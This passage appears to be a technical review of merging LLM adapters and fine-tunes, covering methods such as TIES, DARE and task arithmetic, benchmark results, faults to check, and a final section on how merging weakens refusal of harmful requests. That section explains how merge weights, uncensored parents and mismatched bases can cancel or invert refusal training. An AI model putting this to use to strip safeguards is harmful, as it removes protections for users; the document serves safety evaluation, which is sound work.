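U contains output directions that all the adapters share, Σ contains the strengths of those directions, and V_i describes how adapter i uses them. KnOTS merges the V_i with a method such as TIES and multiplies the result by UΣ. KnOTS makes no difference to task arithmetic, because a weighted sum comes out the same with or without the decomposition. The scores below are percentages of the accuracy that the separate adapters reached on their own tasks.

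| Adapters merged | Task arithmetic | TIES | KnOTS with TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight image tasks, ViT-B/32 | 63.7 | 63.7 | 68.0 |
| Eight image tasks, ViT-L/14 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| Six language tasks, Llama-3-8B | 90.2 | 90.0 | 92.9 |

Ilharco and colleagues' best merge of eight full fine-tunes kept 91.2% on the same image tasks, though they trained their models differently. The high language scores are less impressive because all six tasks ask whether one sentence follows from another, and the merged model used a separate output layer for each dataset. A chat model that writes both code and medical advice must handle less similar tasks with a single output layer.

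Low rank may not be the whole explanation, because KnOTS improved TIES by 6 points when the adapters had rank 4 and still by about 4 points at rank 768, the full width of ViT-B/32. *PGSB* (2026) criticises KnOTS for aligning only one side of the changes, and notes that its computational demands grow with the size of the full matrices.

Later papers often repeat that adapters are harder to merge. *Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space* (2025) and *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* both cite earlier work for this. *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025) adds its own results and proposes almost the opposite cause. It suggests that adapters for different tasks concentrate in the same dominant directions of the pretrained model and interfere with each other. It is still unclear whether adapters are harder to merge because they overlap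 too little or too much.

The way adapters are trained can make a large difference to how well they merge. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) switches adapters on gradually during fine-tuning. A linear merge of Llama-2-7B adapters trained this way averaged 58.53%, compared with 47.17% for ordinary adapters. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) found no sign that destructive interference was a dominant effect, but its method chooses 20 adapters for each input and weights them by relevance. A fixed merge uses the same weights for every input.

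Merging can also cause damage that accuracy scores don't show. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that merging can bring reasoning text back into a model's output and attributes this to conflicts in the final layers.

### A test with public adapters

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, covering mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. They merged the full weight changes, using a density of 0.5 for TIES and DARE.

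| | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.7 | 62.8 | 15.4 |
| Plain sum, λ = 1 | 60.3 | 44.5 | 14.2 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | 70.5 | 56.1 | 17.0 |
| TIES | 71.2 | 54.3 | 17.2 |
| DARE | 62.2 | 45.7 | 14.4 |
| Standard error, about | 1.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

DARE again did about as well as the plain sum. Task arithmetic and TIES matched the base model on GSM8K, but none of the four adapters clearly improved the GSM8K score on its own. As in the in-the-wild study, a merge could score well just by staying close to the base model, so this test can't show whether TIES preserves a useful skill.

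The loss from the plain sum also seems to come more from the adapters' individual effects adding up than from interference between them. Applied alone, the mathematics adapter changed the GSM8K score by −4.7 points, the general one by −5.3, the code one by −2.2 and the medical one by +1.6. These changes total −10.6, and merging the adapters by plain sum changed the score by −10.4. Each figure has a standard error of more than a point, so the close match is partly luck.

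The length of an adapter's change was a poor predictor of its effect. The mathematics adapter's change had a length of 16.6 and the general adapter's only 1.1, yet they did similar harm on GSM8K. TIES would still resolve most sign conflicts in favor of the mathematics adapter because its change is larger.

Good weights also varied. Hugging Face's guide to merging adapters suggests starting with weights of 1.0 and says that higher values typically work better. In this test, however, a plain sum at 1.0 did much worse than one at 0.5. Aharon and colleagues also searched for the best weight for each adapter on 200 practice problems, and the search chose −0.5 for the mathematics adapter. The resulting merge scored 67.2 on the full GSM8K test, better than the plain sum but worse than task arithmetic. PEFT has accepted negative weights since version 0.18, according to release notes on SourceForge.

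Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 already had some mathematical ability, scoring 49.8 on GSM8K. A mathematics adapter raised the score to 52.7, and a second adapter lowered it to 36.5. Merging the two adapters using task arithmetic with λ = 0.5 gave a score of 49.2, which avoided most of the second adapter's damage but lost the mathematics adapter's gain.

### Faults to check for

Aharon and colleagues surveyed 80 public adapters from search results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and found that the most common fault was applying an adapter to the wrong base model. Of the 62 adapters that loaded, 41 named a different base in their configuration files. Only six of the 80 passed the team's checks on both the base and the size of the change the adapter makes. Many of the others would work on their own base, so the survey measures how often a search leads to the wrong adapter rather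 than how many adapters are defective.

One adapter was listed as suitable for Llama 3.1 on its web page, but as a Llama 3 adapter in its configuration file. Adding it to the four-adapter sum reduced the GSM8K score from 61.5 (a rerun of the 60.3 above) to 38.1. Aharon and colleagues blame the mismatch, but they report no test of the adapter on Llama 3, and its change was also nearly three times as long as the mathematics adapter's. The size of that change or the adapter's training could therefore explain some of the loss.

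A quick trial may not reveal the problem. On ten short prompts, this adapter changed the model's predictions about as much as the sound adapters did. The distance check for full fine-tunes doesn't work here either, because an adapter doesn't contain its base model's weights. The `base_model_name_or_path` entry in `adapter_config.json` is the first thing to check.

An adapter can also have almost no effect. One "code" adapter in the study had a total length of 0.02 and left the model's answers practically unchanged. The usual test of each parent alone reveals this problem. The harmful requests in that test are also important here, because even an adapter trained on harmless data can weaken refusals.

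`linear` and the other options that combine factors require adapters of the same rank, but `cat`, `svd` and folding accept different ranks. Differences in the scaling factor s are easier to miss. In the four-adapter merge, s was 1 for the mathematics adapter (α = 8, r = 8) and 2 for the others (α = 64, r = 32). A script that adds the BA products without s would halve the contribution of the other three relative to the mathematics adapter. Some adapters set s to α/√r instead of α/r, which gives about 11.3 for α = 64 and r = 32.

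Adapters may also cover different layers. If only one of two adapters changes a layer, plain averaging halves that change, while the original version of TIES does not. A script that averages the LoRA factors separately, with zeros for the missing ones, cuts the change to a quarter.

Developers often save memory by training an adapter on a base rounded to four bits (QLoRA). The adapter is then fitted to the rounded weights, so folding it into the original base gives a model that differs from the trained one by the rounding error. Folding it into the rounded base and rounding again can be worse. The rounded weights sit on the permitted levels, so any change smaller than half the gap between levels disappears. If the levels are 0.01 apart, a change of 0.002 has no effect. Saving the folded model in 16-bit format avoids this second rounding, and comparing its answers with those of the base running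 with a separate adapter shows whether folding changed anything. Combining the adapters without folding them doesn't change the base. Hugging Face's guide does this with three adapters over a four-bit copy of TinyLlama.

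## How much capability survives and how to choose settings

A merged model usually keeps part of what each parent learned. How much it keeps depends on the parents and how far the merge moves the weights at least as much as on the merging method. The best evidence comes from studies that merged many different sets of models, but they measure retained capability in different ways.

One common measure divides the merged model's score on a task by the score of the parent trained for that task. Another asks how much of the parent's improvement over the base model is left:

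normalised score = merged / parent

share of gain kept = (merged − base) / (parent − base)

Suppose the base scores 60 on a task, the parent 80 and the merged model 70. The merged model's normalised score is 70/80, or 0.875, but it has kept only half of the parent's gain over the base. The base's own normalised score is 60/80, or 0.75. High normalised scores are therefore easy to reach on tasks that the base already does fairly well.

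### Parents trained for the merge

Early tests mostly merged two or three models with fewer than seven billion weights. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024), whose first author also led the work on TIES, tested merges of up to eight models, with up to 64 billion weights each. The researchers used four sizes of PaLM-2, a family of Google models from 2023. At each size they had two base models, one only pretrained and one also instruction-tuned, meaning fine-tuned on many kinds of task written as instructions. They excluded the experiment's tasks from the instruction data.

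The team fine-tuned each base model separately on each of eight task categories, including summarisation, sentiment analysis and paraphrase recognition, which produced 64 parent models. They then made 384 merges, combining two, four, six or eight parents at a time by plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES or DARE-TIES, with three random choices of parents for each setting.

Merged models kept much more capability when the base was instruction-tuned rather than only pretrained. For models with eight billion weights merged by task arithmetic, going from two parents to eight lowered the normalised score from 0.66 to 0.39 with the pretrained base, but only from 0.91 to 0.86 with the instruction-tuned base. Larger models also merged better, with few exceptions, and merges of the 64-billion-weight instruction-tuned models performed almost as well as their specialised parents.

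Yadav and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning separates the weights for different tasks more cleanly, so changes for one task disturb the others less. Some of the difference may also come from the normalised score used to measure it. An instruction-tuned or larger base model can already do many of these tasks without specialist fine-tuning, so its merges start from a higher score even if they keep the same share of the gain from fine-tuning. Under either explanation, it is better to fine-tune the parents from the strongest available base.

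For the largest instruction-tuned models, all four methods gave about the same results, regardless of the number of parents. The team hypothesized that such models have far more weights than they need to fit the fine-tuning data, which leaves little interference for TIES or DARE to remove. But the parents' task vectors may also have been similar in size, because one team had trained all of them with the same procedure. Large differences in size are one of the things that make TIES and DARE work poorly. Later tests with parents from different developers found much larger gaps between methods.

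### Parents taken from public repositories

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* tested whether merging public fine-tunes that happen to share a base gives a better general model. The twelve parents for each base had little in common. Those for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct included an Italian model and a finance model, and those for Qwen3-8B included one that proves mathematical theorems. For each base, the team merged 15 random sets of two, four, six, eight and ten parents, and also merged all twelve. They scored the merged models on 16 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

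The table gives the average change from the base model's accuracy, in points, across the four base models. Their own accuracy averaged 55.3%.

| Number of parents | Task arithmetic | TIES | Model Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merge) | −1.11 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| 4 | +0.50 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| 8 | +0.87 | +0.17 | +0.10 |
| 12 | +1.02 | +0.13 | +0.13 |

Only task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model. With six or more parents, all its merges scored higher than the base, although only a quarter of the parents did so on their own. With all twelve parents, the gain was only about one point.

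This version of task arithmetic was in effect a plain average, because it used equal weights and λ = 1, and MergeKit divided by the total merge weight. The mean of twelve task vectors of equal length at right angles to one another is only 1/√12, or about 0.29, times as long as each vector. The merge therefore stayed closer to the base than a typical parent did. Averaging probably cancelled much of the damage that individual fine-tunes had done to general ability and kept changes that several parents shared.

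Model Stock, a method first designed for image models, stays even closer to the base. It moves from the base towards the average of the parents by a fraction that depends on N, the number of parents, and θ, the average angle between them:

t = N cos θ / (1 + (N − 1) cos θ)

For twelve parents with a cosine of 0.01, t is about 0.11, so the merged model has moved about a tenth of the way to the average. This makes serious damage unlikely but leaves very little of any parent's skill.

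Newer methods that break the task vectors into their main directions and then rescale or realign them did worse. With twelve parents, TSV-Merge scored 2.36 points below the base and Iso-C scored 5.36 points below. Both moved the weights much further than the other methods. For the two smaller base models, their merges were often at a distance of 100 to 300 from the base, compared with less than 50 for plain averaging and TIES.

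The in-the-wild study also reports that task arithmetic usually beat the best single fine-tune for three of the four bases. Its table doesn't support this claim, because nine of the twelve Qwen3-4B fine-tunes scored higher than the one used as the "best" reference. For both Qwen models, the reference fine-tune scored lower than the base. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reference scored 59.0 and the base 56.9, but the average of all twelve fine-tunes was 0.58 points below the reference. A user who can identify the best fine-tune may therefore gain nothing from merging it with the rest.

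These results and those for PaLM-2 mostly measure different things. Yadav and colleagues trained each parent for one category of task and scored the merge on that category, so their main results measure whether a skill survived. The in-the-wild study drew parents at random and used tests that few of them had been trained for. None of its 16 benchmarks tests whether a merge can still prove a theorem or write good Italian. An averaged model that loses nearly all of both skills can still look like a success if its general accuracy rises by a point.

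A smaller experiment in the same study used better-matched parents. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the team merged three mathematics models with three medical ones and tested the merged models on questions from both fields. With task arithmetic and TIES, merging all six gave nearly the same scores as merging only the three from the relevant field. Adding models with a different skill to a merge can therefore cause little additional loss, though a merge of three specialists is a lower standard to match than the best of the three.

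MergeBench (2025), a benchmark for merging specialised language models, is closer to the PaLM-2 experiments. Each of its parent models has a clear role, and five of them (for instruction following, multilingual ability, mathematics, code and safety) are among the twelve that the in-the-wild study used for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The in-the-wild study cites MergeBench and Cohere's Command A report (2025) as evidence that merges can keep much of their parents' skill in each field but don't exceed it.

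### When the method makes a large difference

In *Souper-Model*, Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference between methods. They merged three public models, each with eight billion weights and trained to use software tools. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model calls the right function with the right inputs. LongBench tests models on long documents, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and TruthfulQA tests whether it rejects common misconceptions offered as answers. All figures are percentages.

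| | BFCL | MMLU-Pro | LongBench | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolACE-2-8B | 68.7 | 34.1 | 30.9 | 67.8 | 53.3 |
| xLAM-2-8b | 72.4 | 33.1 | 24.4 | 28.5 | 54.2 |
| watt-tool-8B | 67.8 | 34.2 | 22.7 | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| TIES | 43.8 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| DARE | 44.4 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 49.7 | 54.8 |
| DARE-TIES | 43.4 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 47.3 | 54.5 |
| Weighted average | 76.5 | 38.9 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 54.3 |

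The weighted average beat all three parents on BFCL and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The TIES and DARE merges scored below the roughly 10% expected from guessing on MMLU-Pro, so they probably often failed to produce a usable answer. They also solved none of the BFCL problems with several turns of conversation.

The damaged merges failed mostly on long inputs. LongBench uses long inputs by design, and the MMLU-Pro test put five worked examples before each question. IFEval prompts are short, and the damaged merges still scored close to 50 on them. On TruthfulQA, they scored slightly higher than their parents. The version used here compares the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, without requiring it to write anything, so it did not detect the damage.

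Maiti and colleagues suspect that trimming and random dropping disable a few neurons on which the whole model depends. That explanation fits poorly with trimming, which resets weights to their base values, not to zero. Too large a λ, DARE's rescaling or a mismatched base could also explain the damage. The comparison also favoured averaging, because the team tuned the merge weights for averaging on BFCL, while the table lists a single density for each of the other methods.

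Wang, Ye and Yin (2026), in *Functionality-Oriented LLM Merging on the Fisher-Rao Manifold*, found a similar collapse when they added more parents. They chose parents from a pool of eleven Qwen2.5-14B models, including a coding model and several trained for long reasoning, and weighted all parents equally. Their own method is a Karcher mean, the spherical average described in the section on SLERP. The scores are averages over five tests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

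| | Two models | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.577 | 0.542 |
| SLERP (Multi-SLERP for five) | 0.575 | 0.239 |
| TIES | 0.540 | 0.253 |
| DARE | 0.501 | 0.239 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.517 | 0.238 |
| Model Stock | – | 0.557 |
| Karcher mean | 0.597 | 0.610 |

The five-model merges that scored near 0.24 performed at about chance level. Multi-SLERP scored 0.244 on HellaSwag, where random guessing among four options would score 0.25, and 0.105 on MMLU-Pro. Plain averaging lowered the average score across the five tests by only 0.035.

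The paper's explanation is that good models lie on a curved surface and that straight-line methods cut across it, more so when the parents are far apart. It also reports that activations, the numbers passed between layers, varied less from input to input in averaged and TIES merges than in Karcher merges. But this doesn't explain why Multi-SLERP, which also follows a sphere, collapsed while the plain average, the straightest method, kept working. When the parents are nearly parallel, Multi-SLERP, the Karcher mean and the plain average should give almost the same result. Multi-SLERP may have collapsed because the version used works on task vectors, which could make it take much larger steps, or because one of the merges was faulty.

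The Karcher mean's lead also needs an independent test. Wang and colleagues point out that the method reduces to SLERP with two models, yet it scored 0.597 and SLERP scored 0.575. More than half of that gap comes from GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. When Wang and colleagues merged two small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, plain averaging, SLERP, TIES and the Karcher mean scored within 0.016 of one another.

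Across these studies, plain averaging seldom did serious harm, while the more elaborate methods produced models that ranged from slightly better than the averaged ones to unusable. Averaging is less likely to damage a model because the merged weights always lie between those of the parents. TIES with λ = 1, DARE at a high drop rate and a plain sum of task vectors can all move the weights outside that region.

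### Merging compared with joint training

Anyone who has all the parent models' training data can train a single model on it instead of merging. This joint training has usually done better than merging on the tasks the parents were trained for. In the original TIES experiments, it beat the best merge by 7.5 to 11.2 points. McClendon found no clear difference on AppWorld, but his test was small.

Merged models can outperform a jointly trained model on tasks that none of the parents were trained for. Yadav and colleagues trained a joint model on all eight of their task categories and compared it with merged models on four other categories, including sentence completion and deciding which noun a pronoun refers to. The merged models beat their base model in most settings. They also beat the joint model when they combined more than six instruction-tuned parents with at least 24 billion weights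 each.

They suggest that averaging over many parent models removes noise each one picked up from its training data, which would also explain the small gains in the in-the-wild study. Joint training on eight narrow categories may have weakened the model's general abilities more than merging did. Merging is therefore worth considering when breadth matters more than peak performance on the trained tasks. Joint training is the safer choice for someone who has both datasets and needs one model to be as good as possible at two known tasks.

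### Merging in developers' own pipelines

Companies that train large models also merge them. Yadav and colleagues name Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 as models built partly this way. They say merging is commonly used to combine versions of one model that differ in their training data, settings or stage of training, or to combine specialist models. Cohere's Command A is an example of the second use. According to Maiti and colleagues, its developers merged models specialised in areas such as coding and function calling.

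The first use is close to the original model soups and carries less risk, because the parents have learned nearly the same thing. Maiti and colleagues tried it with five Llama 3 70B models that they had trained on variations of one data mix. On a test of very long inputs, the models scored from 24.87% to 27.44%. The average of all five matched the best model, so the team didn't have to identify that model to avoid a loss. A tuned average reached 28.0%, about half a point higher.

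Developers who merge their own models know the exact base, can fine-tune all the parents with the same settings, and can retrain a parent that merges badly. People merging public models lack these advantages, so the developers' good results are weak evidence about merges of models found on Hugging Face.

### Searching for parents and merge weights

Maiti and colleagues chose both the parent models and the merge weights by search. Their method takes a benchmark divided into categories and looks for pairs of categories in which the models' scores are only weakly related, such as multi-turn conversations and single requests collected from real users. It then picks the best model for each of these categories, tries combinations of merge weights in steps of 0.1, and keeps the one with the highest overall score.

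| | BFCL, 70B models | BFCL, 8B models | MGSM, 7B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best parent | 78.56 | 72.37 | 50.9 |
| Plain average of all candidates | 68.33 | 69.80 | 47.0 |
| Plain average of selected parents | 78.40 | 74.01 | 47.8 |
| Tuned average of selected parents | 80.68 | 76.50 | 51.7 |

In all three cases, averaging every candidate gave a worse model than using the best one alone. On BFCL, choosing the parent models recovered more than tuning the merge weights did (for the 70B models, 10.1 points against 2.3). CoALM-70B had the lowest overall score of the candidates, 54.49, but was kept with a merge weight of 0.2 because the selection didn't use overall scores. On MGSM, tuning the merge weights mattered more, and the final merged model beat the best parent by less than a point.

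The tuned scores are probably somewhat too high. BFCL has no separate questions for tuning, so the team chose parents and weights using the scores it reported, as it acknowledges. Three merge weights that add up to 1 in steps of 0.1 have 36 possible combinations, and equal weights make 37. If all 37 merges were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the best score would still be about 2.1 points above the true value. Neighbouring combinations produce similar models that answer the same questions, so their errors are far from independent and the real bias is smaller. But tuning on BFCL gained only 2.3 and 2.5 points, so even a moderate bias matters.

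Maiti and colleagues checked for overfitting by testing their merges on unrelated benchmarks, and found no significant losses. This suggests the merged models kept their other abilities, but testing whether the gain on BFCL comes from overfitting would require new function-calling questions that weren't used in the search.

A grid search becomes impossible when there are many settings. Merging two 32-layer models with a separate weight for each layer means choosing 32 numbers, and ten possible values for each would give 10³² combinations. Evolutionary search tries a small fraction of them. A program merges the models using a few dozen random combinations of settings, scores the results, and keeps the best. It then mixes and slightly changes those settings to make new ones, and repeats the process for many rounds. Akiba and colleagues applied this idea to model merging in *Evolutionary Optimization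 of Model Merging Recipes* (2025). According to Maiti and colleagues, one use is combining a model that is good at a task with one that is good at a language.

Evolutionary search needs no gradients, so it can optimise any score a program can compute, including safety test results. But scoring so many candidates makes overfitting worse. With 1,000 equally good candidates and independent errors, the best score would be about 3.2 standard errors too high. Those errors are larger when the tuning set is small, and a score of 70% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.2 points. Aharon and colleagues' search used 200 problems, and the weights it chose did worse than a plain λ of 0.5 on the full test.

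The remedy is to use three separate sets of questions: one to search for settings, one to choose between the few best candidates and simple alternatives such as the plain average, and one for the final score. Changing a setting because of a result on the third set turns that set into a tuning set too.

### A procedure for choosing settings

The comparisons favour starting with the simplest merge and adding complexity only when it improves a measured result.

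1. Collect separate tuning and final test questions for every skill that the merged model should have. Add a general test, and include some tasks with long inputs and written answers, since multiple-choice scores can hide severe damage. Score the base model and every parent on the tuning questions.

2. Drop any parent that doesn't beat the base at its own task. Then compute the cosine between each pair of task vectors. Most pairs in the in-the-wild study were close to zero, but an Italian fine-tune and a model from another developer reached 0.44. Parents that similar may share part of their training, and averaging them gives that part extra influence.

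3. Make a plain average of the remaining parents, and keep it as the reference for everything that follows. Use as few parents as possible, because each of n parents contributes only 1/n of its change.

4. Try task arithmetic with several values of λ. For n parents, a sensible first range runs from 1/n, the plain average, to 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two parents and 0.5 for four. At the top of this range, the merged change is as long as one parent's change if the task vectors are at right angles and equally long. If general ability holds up at the top of the range and the parents' skills are still weak, go higher.

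5. Check how the program uses the merge weights. When MergeKit divides by their total, setting both weights to 0.3 gives exactly the same model as setting both to 0.5. The sweep then has to vary the separate λ setting, or the user has to switch the division off.

6. If one skill survives and another doesn't, raise the weaker parent's merge weight before changing the method.

7. Try TIES if every λ either loses a skill or damages general ability, particularly if the parents' large changes often have opposite signs. Sweep λ again from a low value, because a λ that suited task arithmetic may be far too large. Try DARE only with small changes and several masks.

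8. Compare the best merge with each parent on the final test questions. If one parent does as well on every skill that matters, within the error of the test, use that parent. If users rarely need two skills in the same conversation, keeping two models or switching between adapters avoids the loss altogether.

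## How refusal changes when models are merged

A merged model can gain the skills its maker wanted but refuse harmful requests far less often than one of its parents. How much refusal survives depends first on whether the refusal training was done on the base model or on a parent. The merging method can also change the refusal rate, by anywhere from almost nothing to tens of percentage points.

### Refusal in the base or in a parent

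Let ρ stand for the weight changes that refusal training made, and θ_pre for the model before that training. If all the parents come from an aligned base, the merged model is

θ = θ_pre + ρ + Σ λ_i (s_i + d_i)

Here s_i contains the fine-tuning changes that gave parent i its skill, and the drift d_i contains those that happened to weaken or strengthen refusal. Real weight changes don't separate this neatly, but in the formula no merge weight multiplies ρ, so only the parents' drift can weaken refusal.

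Averaging shrinks drift that differs between parents but leaves shared drift unchanged. Adding two task vectors that share the same drift, with λ = 1, doubles that drift.

If the base is a raw pretrained model and only parent A has had refusal training, the merged model is

θ = θ_pre + λ_A (s_A + ρ) + λ_B s_B

If only one parent is aligned, an equal average of two parents halves ρ, and an equal average of five reduces it to a fifth. The loss is smaller if several parents are aligned and their refusal training changed the weights in similar ways, because averaging preserves the changes they share.

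A merge can look like the first case and belong to the second. Suppose a user names an aligned chat model as the base and adds an expert that its developers fine-tuned from the raw model. Subtracting the chat model from the expert gives s − ρ (leaving out the rest of the chat training), so the supposed task vector contains the refusal training with a minus sign:

θ = θ_pre + ρ + λ(s − ρ) = θ_pre + (1 − λ)ρ + λs

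At λ = 1, no refusal training is left. Merging two such experts with a merge weight of 0.6 each leaves −0.2ρ, which moves the model's parameters in the opposite direction from refusal training.

### What TIES and DARE can do to it

The weight changes that taught an aligned parent to refuse survive trimming if they are large compared with the changes from everything else it learned, such as the format of a conversation. If the base model is already aligned, trimming can't remove its refusal training, and may even protect it by removing small changes that fine-tuning made to the base weights.

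TIES's sign election can help or hurt refusal. Suppose refusal training lowered a weight by 0.10 in one of five parents and the other four left it unchanged. A plain average lowers the weight by 0.02, while TIES with λ = 1 keeps the full 0.10. Now suppose that training on code raised the same weight by 0.15 in one of the other parents. The average change becomes +0.01, while TIES discards the refusal change and raises the weight 0.15 above its base value. The same rule puts refusal at risk when the base is already aligned, because TIES also keeps a drift that occurs in only one parent at full size.

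DARE preserves the weight changes behind refusal only on average, so how much refusal survives can vary with the random mask. With DARE-TIES at a high drop rate, the merged model keeps some of these changes that would otherwise have lost the sign election.

### Merging an aligned model with a less safe expert

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, describe their work as the first evaluation of alignment in merged models. They merged Mistral-7B-Instruct with MAmmoTH-2-7B, an expert in science and mathematics, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical expert. In both pairs they used the instruction-tuned model as the base, a choice they call arbitrary.

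In the safety test, each model responded to 1,733 harmful requests from BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers labelled for harm. Llama Guard 2, a classifier made by Meta, marked every answer as safe or unsafe. The score is the percentage of safe answers. It differs slightly from a refusal rate because a garbled reply can also count as safe.

| Safe answers, % | Mistral and MAmmoTH-2 | Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM |
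|---|---|---|
| Aligned parent | 91.5 | 97.9 |
| Expert parent | 64.8 | 48.3 |
| Midpoint between the parents | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| TIES | 72.7 | 89.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 72.9 | 89.3 |
| SLERP | 75.1 | 82.3 |

In these figures, every merge gave fewer safe answers than its aligned parent, but none fell to the level of the expert. This supports a weaker claim than the paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch". Merges of the first pair kept 30% to 39% of the aligned parent's lead over the expert. Merges of the second pair kept 69% to 83%, even though its expert, OpenBioLLM, was less safe than the first pair's. So the safety of the worse parent alone doesn't predict how safe the merge will be.

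Choosing these merges by accuracy also worked against safety. For each method, Hammoud and colleagues searched a grid of merge weights and other settings and reported the merge with the best accuracy in the expert's field. Giving the aligned parent more weight might have preserved more refusal but lowered accuracy somewhat. On accuracy alone, the merges looked successful. The TIES merge of the first pair scored 53.7 on science questions, against 49.6 and 53.1 for its parents, and that of the second pair scored 74.1 on biology and medicine, against 68.9 and 71.8.

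### Tuning the merge weights for accuracy alone

The results were worse when Hammoud and colleagues chose the settings automatically, using the evolutionary search of Akiba and colleagues. The expert models generated the tuning questions and answers, and none of the questions tested refusal. In the first pair, the share of safe answers fell to 61.6% with TIES and 60.6% with DARE-TIES, both below the less safe parent's 64.8%. SLERP, which has fewer settings to tune, gave 71.9%.

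They then added a third parent, WizardMath-7B, to the first pair. ARC contains school science questions, and WinoGrande tests common sense. LM-Cocktail averages the models, weighting each by how well it predicts the tuning answers.

| | Safe answers, % | ARC | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.6 | 54.4 | 73.5 |
| WizardMath | 80.0 | 51.3 | 74.2 |
| MAmmoTH-2 | 65.0 | 57.2 | 70.6 |
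| TIES, grid search | 76.5 | 59.2 | 74.8 |
| TIES, evolutionary search | 49.1 | 56.2 | 73.2 |
| DARE-TIES, grid search | 72.8 | 59.4 | 74.6 |
| DARE-TIES, evolutionary search | 48.3 | 57.0 | 74.0 |
| LM-Cocktail | 62.3 | 58.0 | 73.6 |

After the evolutionary search, about half of the merged models' answers were unsafe, although two of the three parents had given safe answers at least 80% of the time. This is the closest the paper comes to showing that one unsafe parent can make a merged model unsafe. But when grid search chose the settings, merges of the same three parents gave safe answers 76.5% and 72.8% of the time, so the unsafe answers were due to the settings at least as much as to MAmmoTH-2.

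The search also produced less accurate merges than the grid search did, on both tests and with both methods, so it did not gain accuracy by losing safety. The tuning questions may have been part of the problem. For the TIES merge of Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM, Hammoud and colleagues repeated the search with real medical questions from the benchmarks' validation sets, none of which were harmful requests. Safe answers rose from 79.8% to 89.7%, about the same as with grid search, and accuracy rose from 73.2 to 73.8. The team's own remedy was to add refusals to the tuning data.

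A merge can be less safe than any of its parents because merge weights that total more than 1 place it outside the region between them. If the named base is the aligned model and the experts were never fine-tuned from it, the result can contain the refusal training with a negative coefficient, as in the −0.2ρ example. This may have happened in the evolutionary search, where the tuning score did not penalize it. LM-Cocktail's weights always add up to 1, and its merge fell only 2.7 points below the worst parent, less than two standard errors. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since interference between parents can also damage refusal.

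### Adding one parent to an aligned base

With public models like these, it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from the parents, the base or the merge weights. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *When Skills Meet Safety*, using their benchmark SkillSafe-Bench. They made 120 merged models, each by adding a single task vector to an aligned base. These covered three bases, two parents per base, four methods (linear interpolation, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES) and five merge weights. For each base, one parent was an adapter trained on mathematics, and the other was a public fine-tune of that base that its uploader had altered to stop refusing.

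Each model received 400 unmodified harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. An attack counted as successful only if two classifiers both judged the answer harmful. This rule matched the team's own labels on 84 of 100 hand-labelled answers. The table gives attack success rates for task arithmetic in percent, where lower is safer.

| Base and added parent | Base alone | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1.0 |
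|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 19.5 | 17.5 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no refusals | 19.5 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no refusals | 17.0 | 18.2 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, mathematics | 48.3 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
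| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, no refusals | 48.3 | 50.7 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 65.2 |

The merging method made almost no difference to refusal. For any one combination of base, parent and merge weight, the four methods' results differed by at most 3.5 points. With only one task vector, linear interpolation and task arithmetic should be the same formula, but their results differed by up to 2.6 points. Most of the spread between methods could therefore be noise.

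Merging in the parent without refusals raised attack success, as expected. At λ = 1, attack success averaged 61% on Qwen and 54% on Llama across the four methods. The rise was not proportional to λ. At λ = 0.4, attack success had made 32% of its total rise on Qwen and only 21% on Llama, so an aligned base can tolerate a small contribution from such a parent better than proportion would suggest. By λ = 0.8, however, Qwen had reached 94% of its total rise.

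Adding the mathematics parent didn't weaken refusal in Qwen or Llama, and there is little reason to think it strengthened refusal. Both scored as safer after the merge, but Ma and colleagues concluded that this was largely an artefact of the scoring. Most of the difference came from requests for copyrighted text, where an official check for word-for-word copying cleared answers that the classifiers had marked as harmful.

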